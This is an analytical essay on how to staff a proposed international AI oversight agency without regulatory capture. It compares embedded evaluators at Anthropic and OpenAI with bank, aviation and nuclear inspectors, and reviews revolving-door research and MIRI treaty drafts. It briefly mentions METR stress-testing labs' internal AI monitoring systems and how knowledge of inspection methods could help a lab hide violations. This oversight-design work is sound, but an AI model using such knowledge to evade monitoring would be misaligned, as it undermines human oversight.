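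The New York Fed "categorically" rejected the allegations about its supervisors' integrity and said it based personnel decisions only on performance. Goldman said it did have a policy on conflicts. A federal judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014, largely because the guidance she accused Goldman of ignoring was not a law or regulation. So no court decided whether her superiors had favoured the bank.

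A large resident team can also miss what happens in parts of the company where it has no inspectors. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades by an investment unit with a London office. According to the *New York Times*, around 110 federal examiners worked inside the bank, but none worked in that unit.

### Boeing's certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can go a step further by authorising a manufacturer's own employees to check designs and approve documents on its behalf. Boeing had roughly 1,500 people in this programme, and an FAA office with a little over 40 staff oversaw them.

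Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a software system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. The Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee published a report on the aircraft's certification in September 2020. One of its five main themes was "conflicted representation", meaning that Boeing employees who were supposed to protect the FAA's interests had failed to tell it what they knew.

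In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. The committee's staff found that several of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had faced undue pressure, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it.

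The staff also criticised the FAA's managers, who had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on several questions, including how well the MAX protected its rudder cables from engine debris. A panel appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical in January 2020, judging the delegation system effective and necessary because the FAA could not do all the checking itself. Congress kept the system but tightened it that December, giving the FAA more control over who may act for it and penalising managers who interfere.

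An AI agency might drift into the same arrangement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them complained that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. If the agents run on a model from the lab under inspection, the lab's own product is being used to check the lab, and nobody can question that product about undue pressure.

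### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic compares its new arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for AI companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

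Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture's position is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators need independence, including holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially.

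The nonprofit METR is a stronger choice. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. These terms came out of a negotiation. That week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* quotes a source who said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

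OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms of three of the postings at the two companies.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
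| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Only staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others | OpenAI pre-approves the researchers |
| Publishing | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Own editorial control, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

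The last cell matters most for catching problems before release, which was Apollo's stated reason for being inside the companies. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. So the public could learn about a dangerous internal model only if the committee or OpenAI chose to disclose it. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs, and OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends.

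Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz welcomed the four choices but argued that the terms fall short of what Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without approval, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

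In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones. OpenAI disputed their account, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals could discourage staff from talking.

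Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, concluded that an independent investigation would not let the company control so much of it. The objection is fair, but it concerns selection and access rather than familiarity. Six weeks is a short time for investigators to start identifying with a company. The risk of capture through daily contact is greater at Anthropic, because METR has better access there and has been reviewing the company's risk reports since October 2025.

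METR's record so far is evidence against capture. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though labs give it access and computing credits. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could keep operating if it lost a lab's goodwill. Its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and, with a colleague from another nonprofit, three weeks attacking OpenAI's. METR announced new vulnerabilities in both. But a company that invites someone to look for vulnerabilities expects to hear about them. Telling Anthropic that it should stop a training run, while working in its office, would be a harder test.

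### What the safeguards would cost

Rotation is the oldest remedy for inspectors growing too close to a company, but each new inspector has to learn the company's systems. Suppose an AI agency posts six inspectors to each of five labs, and each needs four months to learn a lab's systems. With two-year postings, inspectors spend a sixth of their time learning, so the 30 of them do the work of 25. One-year postings would reduce that to 20, while the NRC's seven years would leave almost 29. Two years seems a reasonable compromise in a field that changes this fast, with half of each team leaving every year so that some inspectors always know the lab's recent history.

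Rotating inspectors between rival AI labs creates a further problem that nuclear power mostly lacks, because an inspector would arrive at each new lab knowing the last one's secrets. The labs would reasonably object, and the agency might have to keep her from working on the questions where her knowledge would most help a competitor. Rotation also cannot keep inspectors from adopting a way of thinking that all five labs share.

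Mixed teams deal with that better. The agency could pair a former lab engineer with someone who has investigated air crashes or inspected reactors, and who will ask why an alarm that goes off every night is considered normal. The outsider will be slow at first and sometimes wrong. She also needs the power to refer disagreements to headquarters, or the engineer's opinion will usually prevail. Teams could also mix nationalities, since an American and a Chinese inspector are unlikely to adopt the same excuses. But a state that can refuse individual inspectors could undo the mix by rejecting them one by one.

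A separate reviewer at headquarters doesn't spend each day with the lab's staff, and there is some evidence that this distance helps. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) studied American banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating nearly twice as often as state examiners did. State regulators have other reasons to be lenient, such as concern for the local economy, so proximity may explain only part of the gap.

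Davis-Besse and Boeing show the limit of this remedy, because in both cases people above the inspectors or specialists gave way. A reviewer should therefore be able to add to a finding from the site but not erase it. The inspector's original version would stay in the file, and anyone who changed the conclusion would have to sign a written explanation. Under such a rule, Segarra's dispute would have left a written record, whoever was right. The reviewer also needs to see the evidence, so the agency would have to either send a lab's secrets out of its building, where they may be easier for a spy to steal, or pay for the reviewer to travel to the site.

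The agency's own **right to publish** would let it embarrass the host company, which most resident inspectors cannot do. Anthropic's terms with METR are a good starting text, but Anthropic could withdraw them, whereas no single lab could change a treaty. Labs have a legitimate worry that some published findings would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors ask for time to fix problems before publication. Software researchers have long accepted such delays, and Google's Project Zero team gives companies 90 days. A fixed period like that would suit an AI agency too, as long as the lab cannot extend it and the agency can tell governments about an urgent danger at once. The drawback of letting the agency publish is that labs will write less down.

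Last, the agency can keep **records of contacts** that list who met whom, when, and about what. If a reviewer sees that an inspector has talked to the same two managers for six months and to no junior engineers, the reviewer has grounds to move her before anyone proves bias. Keeping the log would take inspectors perhaps a few hours a week, and they would resent it.

The log becomes dangerous if the lab can read it, because it shows which employees are worried. Apollo's duty to bring in OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches gives the company the same information. At nuclear plants, workers can take a concern to the resident inspector in private, and federal rules forbid the owner to punish them for it. An AI treaty could copy both provisions and keep the names of such employees in a sealed part of the log that only a few people at headquarters can open. The lab would then know that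 its staff talk to the agency, but not which of them do.

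## Fixed terms, the return to industry and cooling-off periods

Rotating inspectors between labs does not settle where they go when they leave the agency. Many international bodies make staff leave sooner by limiting how long anyone may work for them. The OPCW, which inspects chemical plants, calls itself a "non-career organisation". Its staff may serve seven years in total, with limited exceptions, under a regulation dating from July 1999 (OPCW, 2003). The IAEA has a "rotation policy" under which first contracts last three years and may be extended to five or seven, and beyond that only in limited cases (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). The policy still covers new recruits, according to IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), a job notice for inspectors who would start training in March 2026.

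### What service limits achieve and what they cost

Limiting how long officials can serve brings in people with current skills, stops one country's nationals from holding a key post for decades, and gives more member states a turn. It also gives superiors less influence over officials, who have less to gain from pleasing them if they must leave anyway.

The commission that planned the United Nations in 1945 took a different view of short service, arguing that staff could not put the international interest first if national administrations had merely lent them and still controlled their future. A career official does not depend on her government or on industry for her next job. An engineer who joins at 31 and must leave at 38 does, because her most likely employers are a ministry at home and the companies she has been inspecting. A service limit therefore gives those employers more influence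 over staff and the agency less.

Fixed terms also mean losing experienced staff, and the OPCW has relaxed its tenure policy. In 2022 its member states took a decision on rehiring former inspectors. A job notice for such posts, OPCW's *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, offers a second spell of no more than three years. In a further decision, OPCW (2023) accepted that the tenure policy might limit the secretariat's ability to carry out its mandate, and gave the Director-General the power to extend the service of up to ten people. Under the latest change, described in OPCW (2025), former staff may compete for certain posts and serve another seven years. They should normally have been away for at least three years and can return only once, and no more than 20 may be in post at a time. Member states will review the policy in 2027.

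Suppose an AI agency has 210 inspectors, each of whom needs six months of training, as new IAEA inspectors do. If everyone leaves after three years, the agency must train 70 recruits a year and loses 35 person-years annually, a sixth of its capacity. If everyone stays for seven years, it trains 30 recruits a year and loses 15 person-years.

In the Carnegie paper, Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's inspection department, proposed letting new staff choose an open-ended contract after a year's probation. The agency could end the contract at any time with a fixed period of notice. This would help recruitment, but it would also let a Director General under pressure from a powerful member dismiss an inconvenient inspector without giving a reason. An AI agency could adopt the idea if it required written reasons for dismissals and allowed appeals.

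Extensions have a similar weakness, because an inspector on a three-year contract who hopes to stay for seven has to keep in favour with whoever decides on the extension. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2012) recommended that the IAEA be more open about how it grants long-term appointments. A non-renewable seven-year term would remove the problem for inspectors, though the agency might want shorter terms for specialists in particular AI training methods, whose knowledge goes out of date faster.

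### Coming in and going out

The rules for staff who join from industry address different motives from the rules for staff who leave for it. A recruit from a lab may feel loyal to former colleagues or want to justify her old work. Agencies usually respond by temporarily banning recruits from handling matters that involve their past employer. American federal officials must normally stay out of specific cases involving a former employer for one year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. EU institutions must check candidates for conflicts of interest before hiring them.

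Staff who plan to leave may let the job they hope to get influence their work, and may later misuse what they know. To limit these risks, governments ban certain later jobs, forbid former officials to lobby their old colleagues, and require staff to report job talks while they are still in post. In the United States, senior officials must tell their ethics office within three working days of starting to negotiate for a job outside government, and no federal official may work on a matter that affects the finances of a company with which they are negotiating.

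| Rules | Whom they cover | How long they last | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Staff who took part in purchasing | One year without a job at a supplier they dealt with; two years without contacting UN staff about those purchases | Refusal of future UN work; the supplier may lose UN business |
| European Union | All officials, with stricter terms for senior ones | Two years in which they must report any new job, which the institution can forbid or restrict; one year in which senior officials may not lobby former colleagues | Disciplinary action, which can include a cut in pension |
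| United States, federal officials | Most officials, with stricter terms for senior ones | No time limit on representing others in a specific case they worked on; one year without lobbying the old department for senior officials, and two for the highest | Up to one year in prison, or five if the breach is wilful; civil penalties |
| United States, bank examiners | Examiners with lead responsibility for a bank | One year without pay from that bank | A fine and a ban from banking of up to five years |

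The UN bulletin is the weakest model because it covers only staff involved in purchasing. An official who had judged a company's conduct but bought nothing from it could join the company the next day without breaking any of these restrictions.

The American rules carry the heaviest penalties but leave former officials free to offer their most useful service, private advice. Robert Khuzami, former head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, moved to a law firm that defends companies. He could not appear before the SEC for the firm's clients for a year, but the watchdog group POGO pointed out that he could still advise them behind the scenes. Former SEC staff must also file a notice if they represent a client before the agency within two years of leaving. They filed 789 of these notices in five years, some within days of leaving, according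 to Chicago Booth.

The cooling-off rule for US bank examiners, which Congress passed in 2004, would suit an AI agency best. Bank examiners are the closest equivalent to resident inspectors, and the rule bars them from taking a job at a bank they examined, rather than from particular conversations with it. But they can still go straight to a rival bank, so an AI inspector under the same rule could go straight to a rival lab knowing the first lab's secrets.

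### The Banking Authority's executive director

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which the EU set up in 2011 after the financial crisis, writes common rules for supervising the EU's banks and runs stress tests on them. *Laughing all the way to the banks* (2019), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that in May 2019 the EBA chose José Manuel Campa as its chair. Until then he had been the chief lobbyist of the Spanish bank Santander. In September the EBA announced that its executive director, Adam Farkas, would become head of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for large banks.

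Farkas had run the EBA day to day since 2011. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, later reconstructed the timetable. A recruitment firm approached him for AFME on 18 April 2019, and he said he had not prompted the approach. He had interviews from May to July and received an offer on 29 July. He told the EBA's chair on 1 August and submitted his resignation the next day.

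He kept all his duties for those three and a half months. He worked on how the EU would apply international rules on bank capital, in which AFME's members had a great deal at stake. In May he took part in an AFME event in Frankfurt. In July he agreed to circulate AFME's position papers inside the EBA, although the EBA said there were no further emails. The EBA maintained that his tasks in this period had created no risk of a conflict.

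Under the EU's staff rules, a new job is approved by default if the institution does not answer within 30 working days, so the EBA's time to decide ran through August. Farkas was on leave for most of that month and withdrew from regulatory matters on 26 August. On 12 September the EBA's supervisors approved the move with conditions. These barred him from lobbying EBA staff for two years after he joined AFME, and from helping AFME or its members on topics he had recently handled for 18 months after he left the EBA. His duty of secrecy had no end date. The EBA cut off his access to confidential information on 23 September, more than seven weeks after he had announced his plans, and put him on paid leave from November until he left on 31 January 2020.

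These terms went beyond the one-year lobbying ban in the staff rules, and the EBA had a serious argument for not forbidding the job outright. EU law protects the right to work, so an institution should forbid a job only if milder conditions would not be enough. Change Finance, the coalition of civil society groups that complained to the Ombudsman, answered that Farkas could still have worked elsewhere if the EBA had refused him this one job.

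The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, agreed with Change Finance in May 2020. She found maladministration in the EBA's approval of Farkas's move and in its delay in cutting off his access. If this move did not justify a ban, she wrote, "no move would". Her most useful point for an AI agency is that the EBA could not make Farkas forget what he knew, which would influence his decisions at AFME even if he never repeated it. The EBA also could not tell whether he was advising AFME's lobbyists in private.

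The finding could not undo the move, since Farkas had already acted on the permission, but it did change the rules. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2168/2019/KR* of November 2020, the EBA now tells staff to inform their managers of job talks that could cast doubt on their independence. It normally suspends access to confidential information when someone plans to move to the financial sector, and its job advertisements describe the restrictions that apply after staff leave. The EBA also refused to let Farkas take a second post, as a non-executive director of a lobby group for the British financial industry. According to EU Reporter, the European Commission told its own staff not to meet him in his AFME role until February 2022.

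The new notice rule still relies on job-seekers to report themselves. O'Reilly recognised that telling an employer about a job search is sensitive. The problem would be worse in AI, because recruiters contact good engineers constantly. An inspector who had to report every message might be barred from cases involving all five labs without having wanted any of the jobs. A sensible rule would require her to give notice when she first replies with interest, and to withdraw immediately from that lab's cases.

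### What researchers have measured

The prospect of a job in industry could make officials more lenient towards companies that might hire them, or it could make them tougher. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) explains that if companies hire for expertise, officials can show theirs by doing their current job well, which may mean being tough.

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. The office sends each application to a specialised unit, which assigns it to an examiner more or less at random, so examiners cannot pick easy files from firms they like. Junior examiners decide largely alone, because busy supervisors approve most of their work without a close look. Many soon leave for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file patents.

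The working paper *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018, revised 2024) links just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. Examiners who left for law firms approved 12.6 to 17.6 per cent (8.5 to 11.9 percentage points) more applications from the firms that later hired them. The lower figures come from the strictest comparison, between the same examiner's decisions on her future employer and on other firms.

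An examiner who thought well of a firm's work could have approved its patents and later applied to join it, but that would not explain two other findings. Approvals were also about 5 percentage points higher for firms that never hired the examiner but had offices in the same postal district as the one that did. The effect on future employers was also stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners. The patents seem to have been weaker too, since later patents cited them 21 to 27 per cent less often.

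The leniency towards neighbouring firms matters more for AI than the main result. It suggests that examiners were protecting their job prospects with local firms in general, without necessarily having an understanding with any of them. A rule that bars an inspector from a company's cases once she starts discussing a job with it would not prevent this. With five to ten frontier labs, almost every company an inspector visits is a prospective employer from her first day.

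Credit analysts, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay, also move to firms they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but there was no sign that they inflated other firms' ratings. The effect was modest. Tabakovic and Wollmann put it at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

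The timing of any bias towards a future employer is more worrying than its size. Elisabeth Kempf, who studied analysts at the rating agency Moody's, found that those who later moved to banks were on average no worse at rating their future employers' securities, except in their last year, when their performance began to slip (ProMarket summarises her results). Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, found biased forecasts, target prices and recommendations from share analysts in the year before a company they covered hired them. American law already makes rating agencies review the past work of analysts who join firms they helped to rate. If bias is concentrated in the final year, an AI agency could have a separate team recheck everything a departing inspector had signed about her new employer in the previous 12 months. Knowing about this review in advance would deter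 her even if no reviewer ever found anything.

The main study on the other side, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014), traced 336 SEC trial lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also went to criminal prosecutors, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

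SEC lawyers who left for firms that specialise in defending clients against the agency had been tougher enforcers while at the SEC. Damages were 28 per cent higher in cases handled by lawyers who joined firms in the upper quarter of the specialisation scale than in cases handled by those who joined firms in the middle. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7 per cent more likely. However, enforcement was weaker on some measures among such lawyers based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither harsher nor milder than the rest, which is slightly reassuring about recruiting from industry.

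The main limit of this study is that it begins once the SEC has filed a case, so it would miss a lawyer who talked her colleagues out of filing one. An investigator at POGO told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached court. The researchers acknowledge this limit and add that their results cover only accounting cases and average behaviour.

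I think the two bodies of evidence fit together if one asks what a future employer can see.

A lawyer who wins large damages against a company publicly shows her skill, which gives defence firms a reason to hire her. A patent examiner who refuses an application earns no such reputation outside the patent office. AI inspectors would face both situations. A published finding that a lab broke its computing limit would build an inspector's reputation, but choosing not to ask a second question about a gap in the records would go unnoticed. Ambitious inspectors may therefore be tough on obvious breaches and lenient on doubtful ones, which will probably be more common.

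Tabakovic and Wollmann do not think their results alone justify restricting later jobs. A ban could deter talented people from joining, and it would remove the prospect of a better job, which may make patent examiners work harder. These drawbacks would be large in AI, where the agency already struggles to match the labs' pay.

### Moves between national AI institutes and labs

People already move between the labs and the national institutes that test their models. Paul Christiano led a team at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded a research nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. In April 2024 the American institute made him its head of AI safety. In Britain, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had also come from OpenAI.

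The American one-year rule on past employers would not have kept Christiano away from OpenAI's models, because he had left more than three years earlier, though it could have covered his own nonprofit. Britain relies on declarations of interest and managers' judgement. Neither approach is unreasonable for institutes that advise but cannot punish. An agency that could halt a training run would need a rule covering a longer period, perhaps two years for any past employer and more for a lab whose methods the recruit helped design.

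Elizabeth Kelly was the US AI Safety Institute's first director when it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to test their models before release. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. Nothing suggests that she favoured Anthropic, and American law did not forbid the move. The law restricts what former officials may say to the government on a new employer's behalf, especially about specific matters they handled themselves, but it does not stop them from explaining to new colleagues how the institute works.

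Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister in 2023, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, 15 months after he left office. He said he would give the pay to charity. The committee that advised on former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for either company until July 2026, two years after his departure. The committee could not forbid the appointments or punish a breach. The government abolished it in October 2025 and gave its work to other bodies.

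These are prominent people whose moves made the news. An engineer who leaves an institute for a lab may know far more than they do about test methods, but nobody publishes a list of such departures. An AI agency could publish one every year at almost no cost, giving each person's new employer and any conditions on the move.

### The agency's weak hold on people who have left

Dismissal is normally the most severe penalty an international organisation can impose on an official, and it is no longer available once she resigns. The agency has no police or courts of its own, and its staff tribunal exists to hear staff complaints against the agency. After she leaves, the agency can put a note on her file and refuse to rehire her, which is a weak deterrent when a lab is offering her a high salary.

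Pensions give the European Union some power over former officials, but they would work badly for an agency with short contracts. In the UN pension fund, someone who leaves after less than five years gets back only their own contributions with interest. Staff contribute 7.9 per cent of their pensionable pay, which on $150,000 a year comes to about $35,500 over three years. That is about three weeks' pay for an engineer who earns $600,000 a year at a lab, and the lab could easily make up the loss with a signing bonus.

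A contractual ban on joining a lab could be more effective if the agency paid leavers their salary while it lasted. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind kept some British staff on full pay for up to a year to stop them from joining competitors. With 210 inspectors on three-year contracts, 70 would leave each year, and a 12-month ban would cost up to $10.5 million annually at a salary of $150,000. Seven-year terms would cut that to $4.5 million. The actual cost would be lower, because some leavers would not want to join a lab.

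California law voids most contracts that stop people from practising their profession, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. A Californian judge might therefore refuse to enforce the agency's clause, however generous the pay. So the ban has to rest on national laws that the treaty requires members to pass. In the United States, a federal law made under the treaty would override California law.

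The Euratom treaty, which governs nuclear energy in the EU, binds officials to secrecy even after they leave. Each member state must treat a breach as an offence under its own secrecy laws and prosecute it if the European Commission or another member state concerned asks. An AI treaty could copy that clause almost word for word. Enforcement would still depend on national prosecutors being willing to charge a fellow citizen for helping a domestic company.

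A cooling-off period would be easier to enforce against the lab than against the former inspector. The agency loses its authority over an inspector when she resigns, but it continues to inspect her new employer. The treaty could forbid labs to hire former agency staff during the cooling-off period, require labs to check names against a list the agency keeps, and oblige member states to fine a lab that ignores the list. The fine would have to exceed the recruit's value to the lab, which for a leading researcher could be tens of millions of dollars.

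These restrictions would not cover moves into government, because no state would agree to bar its own citizens from its own civil service. An inspector could go home to a ministry or an intelligence agency the week after she left. The agency can take this into account when it assigns work to such staff in their last months, and it can ask them where they are going. The secrecy clause would still formally apply to them, but their own government would be unlikely to prosecute a breach.

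### How long a ban should last

Two years is a short time in banking but may not be in AI. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, systems that could manage a one-hour task on the day an inspector left could manage an eight-hour task by the end of a 12-month ban, and a 64-hour task, more than a week and a half of full-time work, by the end of a 24-month ban. The three-year absence that the OPCW normally expects before it rehires someone would cover nine doublings, or a factor of 512.

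Task length gives an idea of how different the systems would be, though it doesn't measure how fast secrets go out of date. Much of what an inspector learns is about particular models, such as how a lab's monitoring works, which tests a model nearly failed, and how the company arranges its chips. A year later the lab will probably have replaced the model, and a competitor would pay much less for the information. A 12-month cooling-off period seems long enough for this kind of knowledge.

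Some technical knowledge stays useful longer, and a little of it becomes more valuable over time. A training method that failed because it needed too much computing power could be worth trying again once chips are cheaper, and an inspector who had seen the failures could tell her new employer where to start.

Contacts lose very little of their value over time. O'Reilly thought even the two-year lobbying ban on Farkas was arguably too short, because he had built up contacts at the highest level since 2011. An inspector who worked with colleagues for five years can still call them a year after leaving. Inspection methods also don't go out of date unless the agency changes them. Someone who knows how the agency picks sites, how large a discrepancy it ignores and which logs it never opens could help a lab hide something years later.

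The agency can make a former inspector's knowledge of its methods less useful to a lab without restricting anyone. If it chooses logs at random, a former inspector can tell a lab that one in ten will be opened but not which ones. The agency can also change its tolerances whenever a senior inspector leaves. Neither measure protects the names of lab employees who spoke to the agency in confidence, so staff who know those names should have to keep them secret for life, and ideally very few staff should know them.

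Different periods therefore suit different restrictions. A 12-month ban on working for any inspected lab would let most technical secrets expire. A ban on contacting the agency for a lab should last at least two years, and a ban on acting for a lab in a case the inspector handled should be permanent. A job ban longer than 12 months would do more harm than good, because the inspector's skills would also go out of date. Two years away from the frontier could leave her hard to employ if AI systems could by then handle tasks 64 times as long, and that prospect could deter good candidates from applying. During the 12-month ban, she should be free to work at universities and national AI institutes.

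The Director General needs different terms from the inspectors. He will know less than they do about any one model, but he will know ministers, the governors and the heads of every lab, and those relationships will still be valuable three years after he leaves. He could also earn a living in many places outside AI. A ban of two or three years on any paid work for a lab, written into his contract and the treaty before he takes office, would therefore be a small burden that he had accepted in advance.

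## What AI treaty drafts and existing AI bodies say about staff

Published drafts of an AI treaty cover chips, training runs and enforcement in detail but contain very little about inspectors. The nonprofit MIRI has published two versions of its treaty, which differ mainly in whether inspectors would work for an international agency or for the United States and China. Two other proposals, by Andrea Miotti and Judit Bayer, leave the agency to later talks or give AI companies seats in it. None of the four includes a clause like the IAEA's, which forbids staff to take instructions from outside the agency.

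### Inspectors who represent two governments

In the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the list of permitted training methods, receive declarations and coordinate inspections. An Executive Council would appoint the body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall them. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and council members would pay the whole regular budget.

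Council decisions need the consent of every member, so one power could not dismiss a Director-General on its own. That makes him safer from dismissal than José Bustani was at the OPCW. But either power could veto his decisions, block his budget or refuse him a second term. A Director-General who wanted a second four-year term would have to avoid offending either government during the first. The draft lists no grounds for recall and gives him no right to a hearing.

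The inspectors would not answer to him. Under Article IV, a training run above 10²² operations could begin only after inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC" had approved it in writing at the site. Either inspector could refuse or demand changes. The article sets no deadline for their decision and does not require them to give reasons. It applies to every member state, so a company in Seoul would need written approval from the inspectors of two foreign governments.

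Article IX makes the same two governments responsible for checking that nobody is doing forbidden research. They would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and supply embedded auditors to organisations that the technical body judged high-risk. These auditors would be a government version of the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials from a researcher's home state could attend her interview to prevent misconduct. Their presence would protect her from recruitment by a foreign officer, but she would be unlikely to reveal a secret project in front of them.

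The technical body would still have some staff of its own, and their decisions could be worth a lot of money. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately change the computing limits or the boundary of forbidden research for up to 30 days. The Director-General could also judge a type of training safe enough to be exempt from the limits, and the council could cap the number of AI chips made each year. Anyone who knew of such a decision a day early could profit by trading Nvidia shares, which are easier to trade than shares in an unlisted lab. The draft has no rule on what staff may own or trade. Such a rule should cover chip makers as well as labs.

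### A body that may keep nothing back

Article X would have the technical body share more information with governments than any inspectorate in this field has. The body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, and "does not filter or withhold information" from them. This is meant to let both governments check the body's conclusions using their own intelligence services.

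This abolishes, for only two governments, the one-way rule under which UNMOVIC took tips from governments and gave nothing back. If South Korea learned of a hidden data centre in China and told the technical body, the body would have to pass the tip to China. South Korea would therefore do better to tell Washington privately, and the body would lose the intelligence it was supposed to collect. In their notes on Article IX, Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the "third party rule", under which a service that receives a secret does not pass it on without the supplier's permission. That rule would protect South Korea, but it is incompatible with Article X as written.

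Whistleblowers would run a greater risk. The same article requires the technical body to run confidential reporting channels and protect informants' identities, disclosing them only when strictly necessary. If an engineer in Shenzhen reported a concealed cluster, the body would have to send her report to Beijing without her name. But if the report described one hall in one building, the government might be able to narrow its source to five or six people. The simplest fix would be to exempt whistleblowers' reports and governments' tips from the duty to share, which would still cover declarations, monitoring data and inspection results.

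A third conflict concerns access to models. Companies must hand over checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, when the technical body asks for them. Article XIII bars states from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but Article X arguably entitles them to checkpoints as something the body "receives". If a Chinese analyst and an American colleague on the staff disagreed about whether the Chinese government was entitled to a checkpoint, the text would not settle the question. Under an oath of loyalty to the body, both would at least know to ask its lawyers rather than their governments.

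### The version published with the book

MIRI's other draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The two drafts share much of their wording, but this one would create a real international agency, the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), with its own inspectors. Under Article III, a council of 15 states would oversee the agency, with fixed seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and elections for the other ten.

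| | Version published with the book | Agreement by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks large permitted training runs | The agency's staff | American and Chinese inspectors |
| What happens if the checker does not answer | The run may start after 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time | The run may not start |
| Who supplies embedded auditors | The agency | The United States and China |
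| Who learns about declared runs | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation | The agency, the United States and China |
| Who approves an inspection of a suspected site | A majority of the council | Every member of the council |
| Who pays the regular budget | All member states | Members of the council |

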